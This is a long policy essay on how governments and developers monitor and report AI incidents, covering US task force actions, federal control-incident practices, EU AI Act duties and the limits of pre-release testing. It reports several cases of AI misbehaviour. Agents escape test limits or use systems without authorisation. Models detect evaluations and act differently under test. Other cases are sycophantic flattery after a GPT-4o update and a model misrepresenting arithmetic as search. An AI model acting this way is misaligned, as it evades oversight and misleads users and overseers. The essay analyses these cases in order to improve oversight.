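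These proposals concentrate on incidents. *The Closing Window* (2026) also calls for mandatory reporting of AI capabilities and hardware stocks, but mainly so that governments know when to restrain the development of dangerous systems. It favors informing officials about such systems before release. There is thus much broader agreement that governments need more information than that they should link usage data to harms.

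The best argument for linking these data comes from Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They point out that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI and how often that use goes wrong, so they propose estimating harm and exposure separately and then comparing the trends. If use is growing but harm per use is falling, existing safeguards may be working. If both are growing, the problem is urgent. If the data are too poor to distinguish the trends, they advise analysts to give no verdict.

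They also write that practice is far from this ideal. For most types of harm, data on exposure either do not exist or are not public. In the EU, companies must report serious incidents to different authorities depending on the kind of system, and nobody has a mandate to combine the reports. This arrangement is almost the opposite of what Stein and colleagues proposed.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses their three kinds of information to describe monitoring after release. But it says the field has not yet solved how to collect and link this information systematically, or how to give companies a reason to take part.

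### What governments have tried

Britain has tried collecting something close to the data point on tool use. Merlin Stein, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, developed a monitor of AI agents' tools as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model classified each tool by whether it read data, analysed data or took action, such as sending an email. Human experts who checked the classifications agreed with them 78% of the time.

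Over those 16 months, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. The growth in payment tools was more relevant to the financial authorities. Stein found that the number of servers (small programs that offer tools to agents) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 by February 2026. Stein also saw a trend towards direct payments in cryptocurrency, which are often hard to reverse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, which summarises the research, includes a dashboard of monthly installations worldwide.

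A regulator could use such a trend to decide which companies to interview or what data to request. But a download does not show whether an agent used the tool or for what purpose, and the monitor does not cover tools that companies keep private. Stein expects the method to become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, because a tool such as a web browser can be used for almost anything. The method would stop being useful if agents began to write their own tools as needed.

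The project used only public data and needed no logs from AI companies, so in that respect it resembles Whittlestone and Clark's proposal more than the later one. It is a useful early warning system, and probably a cheap one, but the published study doesn't link the tools to incidents or losses, so it doesn't test whether linked monitoring works.

Governments have gone further with incident reporting. California requires a few frontier developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York will do so from 2027. These requirements partly match the suggestion that governments mandate reports of major incidents. Neither state requires the reports to be public, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

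Progress is less evident on the figures that only model hosts could supply. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, information on AI use by sector and region was still limited as of April 2026, and analysts often had to piece it together from surveys, public registers and voluntary company reports.

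## The case for monitoring by developers with voluntary reporting

Some people would leave monitoring to developers because companies hold most of the data on AI. Governments would ask developers to watch their own systems and report serious problems voluntarily, and would not use the reports to punish them. Stein and colleagues also start from the fact that companies hold the data, but they want governments to collect it because companies have little reason to share it. The US government has followed a version of the voluntary approach since September 2026, though it has wavered over how voluntary the reporting should be.

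### Why developers might do it better

Suppose an update to a coding agent causes it to delete some customers' files. The developer can compare logs from before and after the update, find the fault and restore the earlier version the same day. An official would have to hear about the problem, obtain the logs, find someone who could interpret them and then ask the developer to make the same repair. The delay matters more with agents than with chatbots, because an agent can damage many systems before anyone reads a log.

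Developers also already have users' conversations. If they search these for misuse and report only what they find, officials never have to read what ordinary users write. That would avoid the government scanning that Stein and Dunlop warned about, although users would still have to trust the developer.

The argument about candour concerns failures that nobody outside the company would notice. If an agent gets past a restriction during a test and staff stop it in time, the only witnesses work for the developer. Unless one of them tells the government, it has no way of knowing that the company failed to report the event. Punishing companies for the failures they do report could lead them to search less thoroughly for failures and keep fewer records.

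Fixed rules can also become outdated quickly. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* proposed, on behalf of NIST, sorting AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. By October, NIST and two other agencies had defined another kind of incident, in which an agent breaks out of its limits, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A reporting law that used the May categories would not have covered escapes that caused no harm, and the legislature would have needed to amend it within five months.

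The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which AI developers exchange information about threats and weaknesses. In slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If telling a rival about a new jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) obliged a developer to report an incident, its lawyers might advise it to keep quiet. The Forum also warned against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report incidents gives anyone the ability to respond to them.

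Advocates of mandatory reporting accept much shorter deadlines. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so the agency can coordinate an emergency response if necessary. A company will rarely understand an incident that soon, but it could send a short notice on the first day and the analysis later, which would address most of the Forum's objection to short deadlines.

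Mandates can also burden small firms. Staff have to watch for reportable events, decide which ones meet the legal definition and file the forms, and this may cost a start-up with ten employees nearly as much as it costs a much larger competitor. This is a good reason to exempt small firms, but a weak argument against a law like California's, which covers only a few frontier developers.

Developers hold only some of the logs. They generally don't receive logs when others run their open-weight models, or when customers use their models through Amazon Bedrock on its usual terms. Logs also leave out most consequences, although they may well show that an agent deleted a folder. Developers are therefore much better placed to catch an agent that misbehaves than to notice discrimination or changes in employment.

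### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI and often for AI in general, including models already on sale, whereas "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. Trump also issued an executive order that introduced the term across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

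The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the participants, but not Amazon, a model host. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external audits go further than simply trusting developers, but a signatory that skips one breaks no law. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

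To put the accord into practice, the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The charter gives the task force until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

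*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have a body of this kind, which writes their rules and fines brokers who break them. Such an organisation could revise its definitions much faster than Congress could amend a statute, but it could also write rules that suit its members. Whittlestone and Clark feared something similar when they predicted that industry would fund measurement schemes in its own interests.

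The task force had already made its first demand in early October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation during testing. It told all AI companies to disclose and remedy such incidents immediately. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that officials called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. They named no penalties or means of enforcement, so in practice the demand was little different from a strong request. The task force's leaders also warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Other companies may have noticed that this response followed a voluntary disclosure.

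On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without worrying about legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Michael also described progress on standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Reuters described these as possible approaches, and the task force did not adopt a rule or a legal protection.

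Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force advised federal agencies to explicitly limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, because existing standards for taking action may be outdated and discourage sharing. Emergent is a software vendor, and its post dates the task force's meeting to both a Thursday and November 14, a Saturday, so its account of the advice needs better confirmation. Even if the account is right, companies would gain no protection until agencies followed the advice.

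### What the federal practices ask for

More detailed guidance came from three agencies on October 16. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for managing incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker uses a web page to trick an agent into sending out confidential files, the agencies count the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A control near miss is an event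 that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

These definitions do not depend on harm. An agent that escapes its test environment and then does nothing has still caused a control incident. A CV-screening tool that rejects qualified women may harm thousands of people, but it is doing the task its operator gave it, so a government would not learn about it even from a complete record of control incidents.

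Suppose a developer is testing an agent meant to repair software on an isolated machine, and the agent uses an open gateway to reach another company's server. Under the practices, the developer should have monitoring that detects this and a way to stop the agent quickly. Staff then preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agent did from tamper-resistant logs, and do a root-cause analysis to work out why it could happen. Perhaps an engineer left the gateway open, and the agent's instructions never mentioned other companies' machines. The developer records the lessons in an after-action report and strengthens the containment before restarting the agent. It should also contact the other company, notify the government and share information publicly.

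*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this as "much more than an email to Washington". Developers can report incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA or CISA. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them, because the owner of a compromised server might notice the intrusion first. Much of the agencies' advice concerns preparation, such as running drills, agreeing on severity scores, limiting each agent's access to what its task requires and expecting agents to "locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

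The agencies wrote the practices primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices emphasise models that companies have not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. The government would therefore learn more from these reports about events inside laboratories than about products in use. It is also less clear who should report on those products. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

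### Safe harbours

A company that follows these practices will create a written account of what failed, when it found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this account could be as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The company might respond by putting lawyers in charge of the investigation and keeping its written conclusions vague, which would make the report of little use to anyone. Supporters of voluntary reporting therefore want a safe harbour, which is a promise, within stated limits, not to use a company's reports against it.

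The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already limits American companies' liability when they share certain information about cyber threats and defences with each other or the government. The Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. It also might not cover reports of an agent making an unauthorised payment without hacking anything, an event the October practices treat as a possible control incident.

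In a December 3 memo on how prosecutors will assess companies' use of AI, the Justice Department said that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors may also count detection and self-reporting as signs that a compliance programme works (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). This gives companies a reason to report, but prosecutors keep their discretion, and the memo covers federal criminal law rather than lawsuits by people harmed by an AI system.

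According to Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the White House wants to rely on those lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, even though experts doubt that US law covers agents that act on their own. Anyone who sues over an agent's behaviour will need to show what the developer knew, and the developer's incident reports may be the best evidence. A broad safe harbour would make those reports more candid, but it would also make the lawsuits that the administration wants to rely on harder to win.

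Its task force has the same conflict. Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which according to Emergent had signalled possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. A company deciding whether to share information with the task force has to consider that Ferguson could later take it to court. Even if a federal agency promised not to take action, an injured customer could still sue unless Congress changed the law.

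Critics of safe harbours worry most that developers would abuse them. A developer could report an incident to gain immunity without fixing the fault, or report the same failure every few months. If the reports also stayed confidential, people harmed by these failures might never learn that AI was involved.

A sensible compromise would treat near misses differently from events that hurt someone. A near miss has no victim to compensate, so governments lose little by giving reports of it strong protection, and they may get early warnings they could not get otherwise. When someone is harmed, the law could keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs and facts available to the victim. Companies that concealed the event or failed to fix the problem would lose the protection. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber reporting rules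 to stated public purposes. This split would do that for AI, with near-miss reports used mainly for learning and reports of harm also used to help establish who was responsible.

### How well developers monitor themselves

A safe harbour can only encourage developers to report problems they have detected, and they do not always detect problems quickly. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

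NIST, NSA and CISA seem to expect gaps in monitoring, because they ask developers to validate and secure their monitoring systems and to work with independent auditors and evaluators. But developers can ignore this advice. If a developer does so and then reports few incidents, the government cannot tell whether the developer's agents behave well or its monitoring misses incidents.

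## What tests before release can miss

A clean test result can be as hard to interpret as a low count of reported incidents, because the model may be reliable or the testers may have tried too few inputs, or the wrong ones. Controlled tests are good at showing what a model can do, as the British cyber tests did, but a government that relies on them also needs to know how well they predict what a model will do in use. Rao and colleagues list invented facts, flattery and security holes among the problems found after release.

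### Rare failures

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 prompts and it fails on none of them. If the model fails on each prompt with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the testers rule out any failure rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.03%.

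If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would fail 300,000 times in a billion requests. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. Testers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. That many failures might be acceptable if the model only wrote clumsy summaries, but a single failure could be too many if it gave someone usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

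The rule also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If testers ask ordinary questions and some users try to trick the model, the real failure rate could be well above the bound. The prompts also need to be independent, because testers learn much less from 10,000 rewordings of the same hundred questions than from 10,000 separate questions.

After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that fails 3% of the time could still complete, say, 100 trials without failing. The company later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence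 of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Forecasting failures from small samples

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they record how close the model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that elicits the behaviour once in a thousand attempts and one that elicits it once in a billion would probably both produce no unwanted behaviour in a single trial, but the first is much more worrying.

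The researchers then look at the riskiest prompts. The riskiest prompt in a larger sample is usually riskier, and they found that this risk grows in a fairly regular way as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n shrinks −log Q(n) by the same proportion.

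Suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 at 100,000. The forecast success rate for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is then about once in 2,400 attempts, although the riskiest of the first thousand succeeded only once in a million. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample.

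To test whether a small set of prompts can predict misuse across a much larger one, researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others would elicit the instructions. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

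A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but such an estimate is still considerably more useful than a rule that gives only an upper limit. The experiments were artificial in some ways, though. Most measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because checking every possible set of instructions would have taken far more computation. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and a model that serves billions of requests would require a much longer extrapolation.

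*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a related approach. Researchers measured the risk on 30% of a collection of 309 queries and 25 paraphrases of each, and reliably predicted the chance of meeting a query above a given level of risk in the rest. In both studies, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source. The studies therefore show that testers can extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a larger one of the same kind, which is little help if users start asking for something new or attackers adapt to the model's defences.

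### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more tests will only give testers a more precise figure for its behaviour in tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model had to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real chats and coding sessions. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models tested, the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

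OpenAI's own evaluations were even easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

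These experiments show that models can recognise tests when asked to. Models also do this without being asked. Forkast reported that Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

The effect on behaviour is less consistent. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted the internal activity of open models to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being tested. Qwen3 normally carried out about 20% of harmful tasks that the researchers presented as real. When they weakened its awareness, the figure rose to 42%, so an ordinary test would have made the model look safer than it was. QwQ reacted the other way, carrying out 36% of the tasks normally, 29% with weaker awareness and 56% with stronger awareness, perhaps because a model is less likely to refuse a request it treats as an exercise.

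Anthropic got a result like Qwen3's with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed an internal feature associated with fake or suspicious content, the model said much less often that it suspected a test, and it misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, found only a weak connection between detecting a test and acting differently because of it.

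Recognising a test may make one model look better, make another look worse and have no effect on a third, so an auditor can't lower every score by a standard amount. The auditor would need a separate experiment to find out how each model is affected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, recommends responding to this problem with stronger safeguards after release and better access for outside evaluators.

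### Changes after release

Even a perfect test measures only the system the tester had. Stein and colleagues warned in 2024 that connecting a model to other tools can expand its capabilities in unpredictable ways. Other software around the model can matter too. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a new adapter, the software that connects the model to the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which quotes these figures from the test's organisers, attributes the difference to the adapter, since the model was the same. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but if an application provider made a similar improvement to a hacking agent after an audit, the auditor's estimate of the agent's abilities could be badly out of date.

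Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. This can even make the model behave differently in tests than in real use. For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues trained a model partly on documents that described it as adding labels called type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. They deliberately created a test-aware model to study, and the habit was harmless. A customer could accidentally teach a model a worse habit after an auditor had approved the original.

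Ordinary updates can also change a model's behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For the typical category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. But the largest changes tended to come with new models, which is a good reason to check every release. The researchers couldn't separate the causes of the variation within a release, because OpenAI had also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during those periods.

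### Effects across many users

An evaluator normally examines one answer or one task at a time, but some harms, such as those from biased CV screening, depend on how many organisations use the same system. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the ten tools make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all the employers use the same tool and it reacts to the same feature of her CV each time, the chance is one in ten. A laboratory test of any one tool would show a 10% error rate in both cases. To tell them apart, a government would need to know how many employers use the tool.

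Tests before release can also miss effects that build up over time. A tester can check whether a chatbot encourages a lonely user to rely on it in one conversation, or in a hundred simulated ones, but can't learn before release how a year of daily conversations will affect that user. Monitoring can follow users for that long, although it may not establish that the chatbot caused any changes it finds.

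### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

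Before the launch, OpenAI evaluated the new version's maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. The company then ran an A/B test comparing users' ratings and usage of the old and new versions, and the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it.

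Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and the launch process had no specific test for it. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It spent two days watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

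OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B test results looked good. It also decided to give hands-on testers more influence, planned to let volunteers try some models earlier, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

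Advocates of monitoring often find this case useful because people noticed the problem in real use after formal tests had missed it, but OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before launch. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic", the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). An outside auditor who compared the Spec with the list of launch tests might well have noticed that sycophancy was missing.

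Data from real users also contributed to the mistake. Their ratings helped make the model sycophantic, and the A/B test then made it look like a success because it measured whether people liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them. A government that collected satisfaction scores from AI companies could have drawn the same wrong conclusion.

OpenAI corrected the flattery quickly and without a government's help. The problem was also easy to notice, because users could see it themselves. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A fault that affected only one in 10,000 of them would have reached 50,000 people a week, but might have caused too few complaints for anyone to see that they were related.

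### How far better tests could help

Supporters of testing can reply that most of these failures call for better tests. OpenAI now checks for sycophancy before launch. Li and colleagues suggest that evaluators report how easily models can recognise each test as a test, alongside its result. Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, so that it behaved during a test as it did in use. An auditor with access to a model's internals could try the same technique.

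OpenAI has gone furthest towards making tests resemble real use. In the method Williams and colleagues describe, it takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data and removes identifying information. It then replaces the old model's last answer in each conversation with one from the new model. Another model checks the new answers for misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the rate it finds to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

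The forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have produced a forecast of 15. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13.

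The method did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing would change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4 it beat that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and it did no better overall. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", OpenAI's term for a model using its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

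Rare failures would remain a problem. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. Testers can search for rarer failures with prompts designed to provoke them, and should do so for the most dangerous ones. But finding a failure this way does not show how often users will encounter it.

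Old conversations can't represent uses that have not begun yet. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year before. A simulation based on the previous year's conversations would have included too few of these requests. The method also regenerates one reply at a time, so it can't show how a person changes over months of use, or whether ten employers have rejected the same applicant.

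The best version of the test also requires private records of how people use the models already on the market, which only developers have. Williams and colleagues tried replacing these records with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could still learn something useful from the public conversations, but would need the developer's usage data to forecast as accurately as the developer.

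## What the law already requires companies to report

An outside auditor can get a developer's usage data only if the developer agrees to share it or a law requires it to. Laws on AI incidents rarely require this. As of December 2026, most of them require a company to notify an authority after a severe event, such as a death, but let it keep its ordinary logs private. The European Union imposes the broadest duties but has postponed many of them. American state laws are narrower, covering a few developers and very few kinds of event.

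### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The EU's AI Act has two main reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Both duties depend on the term "serious incident". The definition, which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

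- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to meet the definition, even if the system causes it only indirectly. For example, if an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it sends home a patient who then dies, the event could count. If the doctor notices the mistake in time, the event is a near miss and doesn't meet the definition.

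The definition also covers some harms that the American practices on control incidents leave out, such as bias against women in a CV-screening tool, which may breach EU anti-discrimination law.

### High-risk systems

Under *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk, consolidated text), the provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. In this example, the provider is the software firm that sells the screening tool. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

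Article 72 requires much of what advocates of monitoring recommend, but it does not oblige the provider to send the results to anyone. The provider puts a monitoring plan in its technical documentation, which regulators can inspect, and keeps the data.

The Act originally required the European Commission to write a binding template for these plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. According to its preamble, this will give companies more flexibility to suit the monitoring to their own organisation. But regulators will find it harder to combine the results. If one maker of screening tools tracks how often employers overrule its advice and another tracks complaints from applicants, nobody can compare their results.

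Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. This authority is a national regulator that checks products on sale. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due, at the latest, 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

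After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until it has told the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission. Stein and colleagues wanted governments to connect what they learn to specific corrective measures, and Article 73 does so more explicitly than most AI laws.

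However, requiring a causal link could make discrimination hard to report, because the maker of the screening tool rarely sees the hiring records and the employer may never analyse them. Both companies could fail to report a bias without hiding anything, because neither had noticed it.

Reports will also go to different authorities. If a model's developer also makes the screening tool, the report generally goes to the AI Office under the Omnibus. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If an unrelated firm builds a tool on the same model, that firm reports to a national authority. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already report deaths and injuries under medical device law. National authorities must pass every Article 73 report they receive to the Commission, so the Commission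 should eventually see most reports. But Mengesha and colleagues noted that nobody has a mandate to combine reports from all these channels.

### When the high-risk duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national regulators.

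The timing of Articles 72 and 73 is more confusing, because they are in a different chapter of the Act and the Omnibus did not change their date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* says both have applied to AI in regulated products since August 2, 2026. But they probably have little or no practical effect yet, because the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk don't apply until the new dates, and the Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly.

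That exemption could last for years. For example, a firm that starts selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers without monitoring it under Article 72 or reporting incidents under Article 73, as long as the firm doesn't significantly change the design. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

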